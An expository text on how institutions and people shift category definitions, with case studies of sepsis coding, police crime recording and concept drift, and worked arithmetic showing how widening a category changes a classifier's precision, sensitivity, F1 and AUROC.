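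The simplest way to handle a break of this kind is to compare only figures from the same side of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* uses only official figures from 2018 onwards, which avoids the break but rules out longer comparisons. Even within that series, the way deaths are identified has begun to change. In 2023 NCHS started asking states to verify the checkbox for women reported as pregnant when they died, and in 2024 it extended the request to women reported as pregnant in the preceding year. Tsai reports official rates of 18.6 in 2023 and 17.9 in 2024 in *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data*. Most of the drop from 2021 probably reflects the end of the pandemic's worst phase, but some of it may come from states removing false cases they would previously have left in.

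## How institutional pressure moves a definition

An analyst who knows when a definition changed can usually estimate what the change did to the count. But institutions also change definitions without announcing it, and sometimes without noticing. In practice, a category depends on the written criteria, on how strictly people apply them, on who those people are, and on which records reach them. A change in any of these can move the category:

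| What changes | Who may gain | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The institution announces new criteria | Often the staff who apply them, as when the 2022 Lyme revision spared health departments work they could no longer manage | A dated text, and usually a step in the count around that date |
| Staff apply the same criteria more loosely or more strictly | Whoever the count rewards | No new text, but an outside reviewer who marks old and new records by one standard finds that staff labels have shifted |
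| Different people or software assign the labels | Managers who want cheaper or more consistent records | Staffing or software records, and steps on different dates in different offices |
| Different records go for labelling | Staff who want to find more cases, or to have fewer to deal with | A change in how many items staff test or review |

Institutional pressure can widen or narrow a definition. A hospital may earn more from a wider category, and a commander may want a wider one to get more targets, but a police force that has promised to reduce crime looks better with a narrower one.

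### Sepsis in bills and in clinical records

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. US hospitals put diagnosis codes on the bills they send to insurers, and researchers have often counted these codes to track the disease. Between 2009 and 2014, the codes showed sepsis becoming much more common and much less deadly.

Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, checked this against clinical records. They wrote one definition and applied it to 7.8 million adult hospital stays from those six years. A patient had sepsis if doctors took a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days (or until death or transfer, if sooner), and if an organ began to fail within two days of the culture. Signs of organ failure included starting mechanical ventilation and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up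 when the kidneys fail. The table shows the average change per year:

| | Billing codes for severe sepsis or septic shock | Fixed clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Share who died in hospital or left for a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |

Compounded over five years, the increase is 63% by the codes and 3% by the clinical criteria. The 95% confidence interval for the clinical trend runs from −2.3% to +3.5% a year, so sepsis may have become slightly more or less common, but any increase was much slower than the increase in the codes.

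To compare the methods' accuracy, study doctors read 510 patient records without knowing how either method had classified them. The clinical criteria identified 70% of the sepsis cases and the billing codes 32%. Precision was similar, at 70% and 75% respectively.

Hospitals had started using the codes more readily. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with a sepsis code rose from 24.9% in 2009 to 30.5% in 2014. That increase of about a fifth is too small to explain a 63% rise, so hospitals were probably also coding more patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues attribute the gap to better recognition of sepsis, including milder cases. Milder cases are less likely to be fatal, so adding them lowers the death rate even if treatment has not improved.

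The clinical criteria could drift too. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a high level is a common sign of sepsis. Doctors were ordering the test more often each year, and the researchers treated a missing result as normal, so extra testing could only add cases. They had therefore decided in advance to leave lactate out of the trend. When they included it, sepsis rose by 3.5% a year, although the threshold for a high result had not changed. Their yearly counts imply that patients who qualified on lactate alone made up 7% of cases in 2009 and 23% in 2014, though the set of hospitals also changed.

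It is harder to show that money caused the change in coding. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence for two causes, growing awareness of sepsis and financial incentives to record more severe illness. Comparing codes with clinical records cannot separate their effects.

In Hong Kong, by contrast, funding for public hospitals does not depend on diagnosis codes. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, applied a similar clinical definition to 13.5 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2018. Sepsis rose by 2.8% a year under the clinical definition but fell by 4.0% a year when measured by explicit sepsis codes. In a review of 500 records of patients with infections, those codes identified only 5% of the sepsis cases. Ling and colleagues suggest that the lack of specialist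 coding staff, poor training and the absence of a link to funding may all have contributed. These results fit the idea that payment increases sepsis coding in the US, but the two systems differ in many other ways. The Hong Kong figures also show that coded and clinical trends can diverge widely even when funding does not depend on the codes.

### Crime figures under targets and under inspection

Police forces in England and Wales use a national standard and the Home Office Counting Rules to decide when to record a report as a crime. They must record any allegation unless there is credible evidence against it. For years, some forces also had targets for reducing crime. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) concludes that these targets gave officers a reason to record fewer crimes.

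In 2013–14, auditors from the police inspectorate, then called HMIC, took 6,880 reports of crime from all 43 forces and checked whether each force had recorded them. According to HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014), the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The auditors also reviewed 3,246 crimes that forces had recorded and then cancelled, and found that 664 of them, including more than 200 rapes, had been cancelled wrongly.

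Officers in effect narrowed the category of crime while its written definition stayed the same. Most of this happened before a crime was recorded. Of the recorded crimes that HMIC checked, 96% were classified correctly, so an auditor who looked only at crime records would have found little wrong.

The evidence on motive is mixed. In the inspectorate's staff survey, 39% of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures, according to Public Sector Executive. Channel 4 News (2014) reported that a fifth of a sample of 8,600 had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record certain crimes. But HMIC found relatively little hard evidence of manipulation, and nobody who alleged it came forward with proof, though several forces accepted that pressure to perform had distorted recording in the past. HMIC mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules.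 Workload may also have played a part, since an unrecorded crime creates no investigation. The police's national lead on recording named both workload and target culture in NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014).

After 2014, the pressure reversed. The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, began to grade each force on its recording, and forces responded by retraining staff and reorganising the work. By the end of the 2021–22 inspections, the inspectorate estimated that forces were recording 92.4% of reported crimes, up from 80.5%. If the number of reported crimes had stayed the same, that improvement would have raised the recorded total by 15%. Before the 2014 inspection ended, the UK government had warned that better recording could push the figures up without any rise in crime. According to the NPCC (2016), recorded crime was up 7% in October 2016,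 while the national crime survey was stable at its lowest level since it began in 1981. The survey asks households what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police, so changes in police recording do not affect it.

The inspectorate calls its measure "crime recording accuracy", but it measures sensitivity, the share of reported crimes that the police record. A force that recorded every call as a crime would score 100%. HMICFRS does look for over-recording and tells forces what it finds, but over-recording does not affect their grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation heard of an attitude of "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us", and one force said it had started "recording everything" after a poor grade. Its score rose substantially, but it also recorded crimes that it later disproved and had to cancel. HMICFRS believes that several forces over-record in some way,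 but the scale is hard to quantify.

Some forces also moved the labelling decision from thousands of frontline officers to a central unit of trained staff. Cleveland's score rose from 83.4% in 2018 to 96.4% after it brought back a central unit and overhauled its recording teams, training and management. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much the unit contributed. London's Metropolitan Police has had such a unit for years without much recent improvement. For knife crime, the Home Office has introduced software that helps to classify records and has made figures from different forces more consistent. However, some forces have not adopted all of the Home Office's classification tools because the tools do not work with their computer systems. Changes of this kind can therefore reach neighbouring forces years apart, much as the pregnancy checkbox reached US states.

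The Home Office has also revised the written rules. Normally, police record only the most serious crime in an incident. From 2017, they had to record stalking or harassment as well. People the regulator interviewed said this led to over-recording of those offences. In 2023 the Home Office reversed the change and removed some minor public order offences from the count.

These revisions make the latest inspection results hard to interpret. HMICFRS's *How effectively do police record crime* (2025) puts the recording rate at almost 95%, and the Victims' Commissioner's *HMICFRS report* cites the rise from 80% in 2014 as a sign of progress. Most of that progress is real, because forces had reached 92.4% before the rules changed. But the Office for Statistics Regulation warns that inspections from 2023 onwards are not comparable with earlier ones, so the last two or three percentage points could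 come from the rule changes rather than better recording. Gloucestershire's rise from 86.0% in 2021 to 97.6% in 2023 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Drift without orders

A definition can also move when nobody has anything to gain. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to decide which items belonged to a category, then made members of that category rarer.

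In the simplest experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the rest, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in stages to 6%. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Those who saw a constant mix did not change their judgments.

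The researchers then tried to prevent the effect. Warning participants that blue dots would become less common did not stop it, nor did asking them to answer consistently. The researchers made the same request of another group and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people in the study. By the researchers' statistical measure, the effect in this group was about 30% smaller than among people with no special instructions, but it was still clear. This was a weak test of payment, since most participants could expect to win nothing. When blue dots became more common instead, the category narrowed.

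The pattern also appeared in judgements closer to those institutions make. When threatening faces became rare, participants started to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, participants acting as an ethics committee rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues suggest that an organisation that reduces a problem may not notice its progress, because its staff start to count milder cases as part of the problem.

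*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor's review of later work, reports that the effect mainly appears when people get no feedback on their answers. A 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues found that telling participants the right answer could reverse the effect, so that they put fewer doubtful items in the rare category. Many labelling teams receive corrections from supervisors, but these corrections keep a category stable only if the supervisors themselves apply a fixed standard.

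Albrecht and Spektor also question whether the effect holds in every domain. They cite two studies of body-size judgements, which found the effect in young women but not in young men. However, the title of the study of men says that changes in the prevalence of muscular bodies did bias their judgements, while changes in the prevalence of thin ones did not. The effect may therefore occur in men too, but depend on what people have learned to care about.

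Their own contribution is a simulation in which they trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, then tested it on a sequence where one category was rare. The network missed 39% of the rare items and almost never flagged a common one by mistake, which is the opposite of the error people made in the dot experiments. A network trained on correct labels to minimise its errors would be expected to favour the common category, so this result reveals little about human judgement. But it suggests that when a category becomes rare, human graders may widen it while a newly trained classifier applies it less readily. The classifier's measured sensitivity would then fall for both reasons.

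Participants in the experiments had no written criteria like those in a surveillance manual, and each made between 240 and 1,000 judgements, far fewer than staff make over years of work. The experiments therefore show that labels can drift without pressure, but not how far they drift in a real office. An auditor can detect a shift by giving staff the same item twice, months apart, but this alone will not show whether the label shifted because cases became rarer or because a manager set a target.

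### What Campbell's and Goodhart's laws predict

People often explain such cases with the slogan "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was restating an idea from the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. In the same decade, the social psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

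For labels, the regularity that matters is the link between the number of real cases and the number recorded. If a police force records a steady share of reported crimes, its figures can track the trend even if they are too low. Goodhart's law predicts that the share will stop being steady once the force's superiors judge it by the total. Under Campbell's law, the work itself may also suffer, as it did when victims of unrecorded crimes lost services they were entitled to.

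Neither law predicts the direction or size of the distortion, or whether the labels will be affected at all. The direction depends on which errors are penalised. When English and Welsh police forces had to show less crime, they under-recorded it, and when inspectors began to penalise under-recording, some over-recorded. A force could also meet a target for fewer crimes by preventing them, which would leave the labels unaffected. A shift in labels is not in itself evidence of pressure, since sepsis coding drifted in Hong Kong without a financial stake and students' idea of blue drifted in a laboratory.

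### Telling a correction from pressure

Many revisions are made for good reasons. The 1993 AIDS definition included women and drug users whom the old list had tended to leave out. Pressure can also correct poor recording. Inspections pushed the police to record crimes that the rules had always required them to record, and the growth in US sepsis coding meant that hospitals were coding a larger share of the patients who had sepsis. A category can therefore become more accurate while its trend becomes more misleading, so a good reason for a revision doesn't make the figures before and after it comparable.

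Four things that outsiders can often find out help to answer the first question.

A revision is easier to defend when it follows new evidence, a better test or a documented exclusion than when it comes just before a target falls due. The 2023 police changes are ambiguous by this standard. They came out of a review of police productivity, so saving work was clearly a motive, but there was also evidence that the 2017 rule had inflated the count.

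When an institution revises a definition, its stated reason is useful if it is specific enough to check against the cases that the revision adds or drops. The objections to the old AIDS list met this standard, and later case reports partly confirmed them. A promise to "modernise" a definition can't be checked this way. Institutions should also say what a revision will hide. One police force told the regulator that recording a single crime per incident could obscure patterns of domestic abuse, and the Domestic Abuse Commissioner has publicly raised similar concerns.

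People should not have the final say over what counts toward a figure used to judge their performance. In each police force in England and Wales, a crime registrar decides disputed cases, and the regulator regards the registrar's independence from performance management as a safeguard. One force described this separation as a "sterile corridor". The Home Office writes the national rules, so the forces don't control them, but ministers also have an interest in the crime figures.

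When an institution restates its old figures under a new definition, readers can correct the trend themselves, whatever the institution's motives. US statisticians made this possible for causes of death by publishing comparability ratios. After the 2023 police changes, the Office for National Statistics published a summary of the differences, but inspectors still could not directly compare their new audits with the old ones. Failing to restate figures doesn't prove bad faith, because re-marking old records costs money.

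Checking the stated reasons and approval for a change only works when the change was announced. If staff have quietly changed how they apply the rules, somebody has to label records from both periods by a single standard, as Rhee and colleagues did for sepsis. That can show how far the category moved, but finding out why is harder. HMIC inspected every police force in the country and found that a fifth of reported crimes had not been recorded, but it could not establish how much of this was deliberate.

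## What widening a category does to each accuracy figure

When an institution widens a category, the effect on its accuracy figures depends on how many people the new definition adds and how often the classifier already flags them compared with everyone else. Those numbers determine the change in each figure exactly, whatever the institution's motive.

### One classifier under two definitions

Take a population of 100,000 people and a classifier that nobody alters. The old definition puts 1,000 people in the target category. The new one adds 2,000, and the other 97,000 fall outside both. Let *a*, *d* and *f* be the shares that the classifier flags in each group:

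| | People | Share flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original category | 1,000 | *a* = 0.80 | 800 | 200 |
| Added cases | 2,000 | *d* = 0.30 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | *f* = 0.01 | 970 | 96,030 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,370 | 97,630 |

Widening the category changes only how an evaluator marks the added cases. The 600 flagged ones were false alarms and become correct flags. The 1,400 unflagged ones were correctly left alone and become misses. The accuracy figures move in different directions as a result:

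| | Old definition | New definition | Rises only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 33.8% | 59.1% | *d* is above zero |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 46.7% | *d* exceeds *a* |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 99.0% | *d* exceeds *f* |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97.4% | *d* exceeds ½ |

In the proof of the conditions in the last column, O, A and R are the sizes of the three groups, in the order of the first table, and T is the total.

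Precision is *a*O / (*a*O + *d*A + *f*R) under the old definition and (*a*O + *d*A) / (*a*O + *d*A + *f*R) under the new one. The denominator, the number of flags, stays the same, while the numerator grows by *d*A. Since *d*A cannot be negative, precision cannot fall. It rises by the share of flags that fall on added cases, here 600 / 2,370, or 25.3 percentage points.

Widening the category changes sensitivity from *a* to (*a*O + *d*A) / (O + A). This is the average of *a* and *d*, weighted by the sizes of the two groups, so sensitivity rises only if *d* is higher than *a*. In the example, there are twice as many added cases as original ones, so sensitivity falls two-thirds of the way from *a* to 30%.

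Specificity is one minus the share of people outside the category whom the classifier flags. Widening the category changes that share from (*d*A + *f*R) / (A + R), a weighted average of *d* and *f*, to *f*, so specificity rises only if *d* exceeds *f*. The change is small here because the added cases were only 2% of the people outside the old category.

For overall accuracy, each flagged added case turns from wrong to right and each unflagged one from right to wrong. The number of correct results therefore changes by *d*A − (1 − *d*)A, and accuracy changes by

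(A / T) × (2*d* − 1).

With the example's numbers, that is 2% × (−0.4), or a fall of 0.8 percentage points.

Widening the category can never raise negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are outside the category, just as it can never lower precision. The number of unflagged people stays the same, and any of them who are added to the category become misses. In the example, negative predictive value falls from 99.8% to 98.4%.

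Many classifier evaluations also report F1, which combines precision and recall. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the formula as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This simplifies to twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the size of the category. Widening the category adds 2*d*A to the numerator and A to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2*d* exceeds the old F1. Here F1 rises from 47.5% to 52.1%, even though the classifier now misses more than half of the category.

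Precision is guaranteed not to fall only if the revision adds people to the category without removing any. If a revision adds A people and drops B, and the classifier flags a share *d* of those added and *b* of those dropped, precision changes by (*d*A − *b*B) divided by the number of flags. It therefore falls when *b*B is larger than *d*A. An estimate from a small audit may also fall because of sampling error.

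### Why added cases are usually harder to find

In practice, *d* often lies between *f* and *a*. Many categories come from drawing a line across a continuous scale, such as the severity of an illness or the size of a payment. Lowering the line adds cases that fell just short of it, which tend to resemble the original cases but are less clear-cut.

Medical researchers have documented the same pattern in diagnostic tests. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons why a test's sensitivity can vary: most tests divide a continuous trait into two classes, and the disease may be more severe in one population than in another. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue examination for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, also reports that severity affects sensitivity.

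Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. In the example above, sensitivity also falls, even though the category has become three times as common. These results are compatible because sensitivity depends on the mix of cases, not their number, and moving a test to a lower-risk population and relaxing a definition can both raise the share of milder cases.

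When *d* lies between *f* and *a*, precision and specificity rise while sensitivity falls. An institution's system will then seem to have improved if it publishes only precision, and to have worsened if it publishes only sensitivity.

There are exceptions in which sensitivity rises along with precision. A hypothetical program from the early 1990s that searched medical records for CD4 counts below 200 would have flagged every recorded case that the 1993 AIDS revision added because of such a count, so *d* would have been 1. It would have missed any patient who had an opportunistic illness but no low count on record, so *a* would have been below 1.

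### Why correcting for prevalence is not enough

People who evaluate classifiers already expect precision to change with prevalence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with two constructed groups that contain the same 100 members of a category and have the same distributions of scores. Members make up half of one group and 5% of the other. At the same threshold, precision is 94.4% in the first group and 47.2% in the second, because the second contains more non-members who might be wrongly flagged.

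Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, drops from 89.2% to 72.8% in the example when the category is widened. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows that when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, precision, F1 and overall accuracy vary with prevalence but balanced accuracy does not. However, a new definition changes which people are in each class as well as how many, so sensitivity and specificity don't stay fixed.

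The usual correction for prevalence fails for the same reason, although the failure can be hard to see. An analyst who knows that prevalence has risen from 1% to 3% might combine the new prevalence with the old sensitivity and specificity:

precision = (0.80 × 0.03) / (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.0159 × 0.97) = 61%.

That is close to the true 59.1% only because two errors happen to nearly cancel in the ratio. The calculation assumes 2,400 correct flags and about 1,540 false alarms, instead of the actual 1,400 and 970. The analyst would still believe that the system finds 80% of the category, when it finds less than half.

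Comparing each figure with a useless system's score reveals part of the artefact. A system that flagged people at random would have a precision equal to the prevalence, so widening the category would triple its precision from 1% to 3%. The classifier in the example is 34 times as precise as random flagging under the old definition, but only 20 times as precise under the new one. A system that flagged nobody would have an overall accuracy of 99.0% under the old definition and 97.0% under the new one. The classifier's accuracy falls less, from 98.2% to 97.4%, so it goes from doing worse than that system to doing slightly better.

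### Why AUROC moves too

AUROC depends on neither prevalence nor the choice of threshold, so it can look safe from changes of this kind. But it compares members of the category with non-members, and widening the category changes both groups. Write P(X > Y) for the chance that someone from group X outscores someone from group Y. Then

old AUROC = [A × P(original > added) + R × P(original > rest)] / (A + R)

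new AUROC = [O × P(original > rest) + A × P(added > rest)] / (O + A).

The new definition removes the comparisons between original and added cases from AUROC, and adds comparisons between the added cases and people still labelled negative. If the added cases are mild, their scores will overlap with those of healthy people more than the original cases' scores do, and AUROC will tend to fall.

The flag rates in the example do not determine AUROC, because they describe only one threshold. The figures below therefore assume that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, with a single threshold flagging 80% of original cases, 30% of added cases and 1% of the rest of the population. Under that assumption, an original case scores higher than someone from the rest of the population 98.7% of the time, and an added case does so 89.9% of the time. Because added cases make up two thirds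 of the new category, widening it lowers AUROC from 0.984 to 0.928.

Widening a category can also raise AUROC. If the scores cannot separate the added cases from the original ones, comparisons between the two groups are no better than chance, and widening the category removes those comparisons. Both directions are possible in practice. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for one unchanged model under three definitions.

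### Redefining errors as successes

Now suppose that the institution extends the definition to exactly the 600 added cases that the classifier flagged, and leaves out the other 1,400. In this limiting case *d* is 1, which is greater than *a*, *f* and ½, so all four of the main figures rise:

| | Original definition | All 2,000 added | Only the 600 flagged cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 33.8% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
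| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97.4% | 98.8% |

Nothing about the system has improved. It has flagged the same 2,370 people, and the institution has reclassified 600 of its errors as successes.

An institution is unlikely to write "anyone the classifier flags" into a definition, but it can get the same result by reviewing only the false alarms. Reviewers reread the records of the 1,570 people whom the classifier flagged wrongly, decide that 600 meet a broader definition, and mark those flags as correct. Nobody rereads the records of the 97,630 people it did not flag, so the 1,400 among them who meet only the broader definition still count as correctly unflagged. The institution then reports a sensitivity of 87.5% for a system that finds 46.7% of the people who fit its definition. This can happen even if the reviewers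 judge every record they read correctly and in good faith.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against a closely related practice called discrepant resolution, in which a manufacturer compares a new medical test with an older, imperfect one, then uses a third test to settle only the cases where they disagree. In the guidance's invented example of 220 patients, the new test and the older one agree on 211, or 95.9%. The third test, which is the best available, agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements. If the manufacturer corrects the older test's results in those eight cases, apparent agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

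Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those seven. The revised table gives the new test a sensitivity of 97.8% (45/46). Applying the best test to all 220 patients gives a sensitivity of 86.3% (44/51).

The procedure can only raise agreement, because it reopens only the disagreements. The FDA points out that even settling each disagreement with a coin toss would improve the result. With nine disagreements, coin tosses would on average raise agreement to about 98%.

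The FDA's remedy is to check at least some of the cases where the two tests agree, using a reference standard, its term for the best available method of establishing whether someone has the condition. Researchers can still learn from the disagreements without adjusting the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, investigated disagreements with additional laboratory tests but did not use the findings to recalculate the panel's published accuracy.

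### The Will Rogers phenomenon

A similar illusion occurs in cancer statistics when survival improves in every group although no patient lives longer. Doctors assign a cancer to a stage according to the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, overall and in each of the three main stages.

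The later patients had also had newer kinds of scan, which revealed secondary tumours that doctors would previously have missed. Doctors now put patients with these tumours in a later stage. These patients had a worse outlook than the others in their old stage but a better one than the others in their new stage, so average survival rose in both. The name comes from a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that the people who left Oklahoma for California during the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states.

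Suppose 80 of 100 early-stage patients survive, and 30 of 100 late-stage patients survive. A new scan moves 20 patients from the early group to the late group, and 10 of those 20 survive. Early-stage survival rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80), and late-stage survival rises from 30% to 33% (40 of 120), but the total number of survivors is still 110 of 200.

Reclassification explained only part of the difference in survival between the two periods. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so finding a cancer sooner lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same day. Feinstein and colleagues also found signs of this "zero-time shift" in the later group. When they classified patients by symptoms, which new scans could not change, survival in the two groups was similar.

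A later study by Pfister and colleagues avoided the difference between periods by dual coding the same cancer patients, staging them first with older diagnostic data and then with all available data. Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999) report the results in *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*. The new data moved 15% of patients from stages I and II into stage III. Six-month survival rose by six percentage points to 89% in stage I, by only one point to 62% in stage II, and by five points to 44% in stage III.

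A more thorough examination can have a similar effect to a new kind of scan. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 16,800 lung cancer patients whose lymph nodes had shown no cancer. Survival rose with the number of nodes examined, up to roughly 11 to 16. The researchers attributed this to fewer staging errors rather than to any benefit from removing the nodes. When pathologists examine more nodes, fewer patients with undetected spread remain in the "no spread" group. US hospitals must now meet a standard for lymph node examination to keep their cancer accreditation, so a hospital that improves its compliance could report better survival by stage without treating anyone more effectively.

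Reclassification raises both groups' averages only if the patients who move have outcomes between those of the two groups, which researchers can check. When researchers applied the 2023 staging rules to 2,969 women with cancer of the womb lining, five-year survival rose by 2.8 percentage points in stage I but fell by 1.5 points in stage II, according to *Improved Prognostic Stratification with the FIGO 2023 Staging System in Endometrial Cancer*. *Understanding the Will Rogers Phenomenon in Cholangiocarcinoma Research and Beyond* reports that reclassifying patients with bile duct cancer appeared to lower the risk of death in both groups, but statistical tests did not confirm the effect. It recommends such tests before anyone invokes the Will Rogers phenomenon.

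The parallel with classifiers is close but not exact. A reader can expose the illusion in cancer staging by pooling the stages, because changing a patient's stage does not change whether the patient survives. Overall accuracy also pools members and non-members, but it can still rise along with the other figures because changing a definition changes whether a flag counts as correct. This happens when the institution adds only the 600 flagged cases.

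### Retrained systems and stale figures

After widening a category, an institution will usually want its system to find the added cases. Suppose that engineers retrain the classifier, or loosen it, with this result:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original category flagged | 800 | 850 |
| Added cases flagged | 600 | 1,600 |
| Everyone else flagged | 970 | 970 |
| Total flags | 2,370 | 3,420 |
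| Precision, new definition | 59.1% | 71.6% |
| Precision, original definition | 33.8% | 24.9% |

This is a real improvement for the wider category, because sensitivity under the new definition rises from 46.7% to 81.7% with no more false alarms. But only 50 of the 1,050 extra flags fall on people in the original category, so the share of flagged people who fit the original definition has fallen from a third to a quarter. A reader who compares the first published precision, 33.8%, with the latest, 71.6%, might instead conclude that flags have become twice as reliable.

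The institution might instead keep quoting the old 33.8%, which describes a system it no longer uses. For the current system, that figure is too high under the original definition, where precision is 24.9%, and much too low under the new one, where regrading gives 71.6%. The regraded figure is accurate for the current system but measures a different category from the one readers may remember.

A figure can also become misleading when the classifier has not changed. The original sensitivity of 80% is still true of the original category, but if the institution now says its system detects everyone in the wider one, readers will believe that it misses one person in five when it misses more than half. After the retraining, the same 80% would be roughly right, since the true sensitivity is 85% for the original category and 81.7% for the wider one. An old figure may be too high, too low or correct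 by accident, and a reader cannot tell which without a new measurement.

Evaluators can update an accuracy figure by relabelling the old test sample under the new definition. If the classifier has changed, they have to run the new version on that sample too.

### When the new figure is a fair answer

An institution accused of inflating its accuracy can reply that 59.1% is the correct precision for the category it now uses. Definitions sometimes have to change, and it would be odd to keep judging a system by a category the institution has abandoned.

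The reply is strongest when the old reference labels were poor. Rhee and colleagues found that US billing codes identified only 32% of sepsis cases, so an evaluator who used those codes as reference labels would count many correct flags as false alarms. Relabelling the records by clinical criteria could raise the measured precision, and the higher figure would be closer to the truth. The FDA recognises the same problem with medical tests, where a new test that is better than the method used to judge it will agree poorly with that method.

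Whether the new figure is correct depends on how the institution arrived at it. When experts construct a new reference standard, the FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen, and that the test's label describe the standard clearly. An institution can do the same for a classifier by settling the definition without looking at which people the change would turn from errors into successes, applying it to unflagged people as well as flagged ones, and publishing it beside the figure. The institution can then give a good answer when asked how many of the people it flags today belong to its present category.

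The rise from 33.8% to 59.1% does not show whether the system has improved, because it consists entirely of relabelled cases. To measure improvement, the institution has to grade the old and new systems under the same definition, whichever one it chooses.

The reply also fails if the institution still uses the old category to justify what it does to the people it flags. A bank might freeze accounts because of fraud, then widen "fraud" to include unusual payments it cannot explain. If its figures match the example, 59 of every 100 frozen accounts will meet the new definition, but only 34 will meet the old one. The bank may believe that an unexplained payment is reason enough to freeze an account, but it would have to defend that policy on its merits, because the 59.1% is only the share of flagged accounts that meet the bank's chosen definition of fraud.

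## Experiments that score one classifier under several definitions

The formulas for widening a category show whether each accuracy figure rises or falls, but the size of the change depends on the records. Researchers have measured this change by labelling the same collection under several definitions. They chose the definitions in advance, from published texts or by a set procedure, so none of these experiments shows what happens when an institution changes a definition under pressure.

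### One sepsis model, three definitions

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Epic says 78 healthcare organisations were using the model's second version in May 2025 and 125 were using the first. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine US hospitals. They trained it on about 250,000 of the group's past patient visits or stays. Then, from March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

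Doctors could not see the scores. This matters because every definition of sepsis in the study depends partly on what doctors order or write down, and an alert might have prompted them to do either. The researchers graded 198,494 encounters under three definitions:

- Sepsis-3, a consensus definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Researchers commonly use it to develop models, and it was the training definition here.
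- SEP-1 is the basis on which the US government's Medicare programme judges hospitals' sepsis care. It requires a documented suspicion of infection, organ failure, and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. Hospital staff normally check up to 20 cases a month by hand, according to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*. Dutta and colleagues used a version that a computer can apply to every record.
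- The Adult Sepsis Event is CDC's definition for public health surveillance. Like the fixed criteria that Rhee and colleagues used, it requires blood cultures, organ failure and at least four days of antibiotics. It is also the foundation of a proposed national measure of hospital mortality, which would give hospitals a stake in a definition written for surveillance.

The model's scores were the same throughout, but its results were not:

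| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| The same area, as a multiple of a random model's | 8 | 13 | 6 |

A precision-recall curve plots a model's precision against its sensitivity as the threshold is lowered. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. By this measure the model did best under Sepsis-3, but by AUROC it did best under SEP-1.

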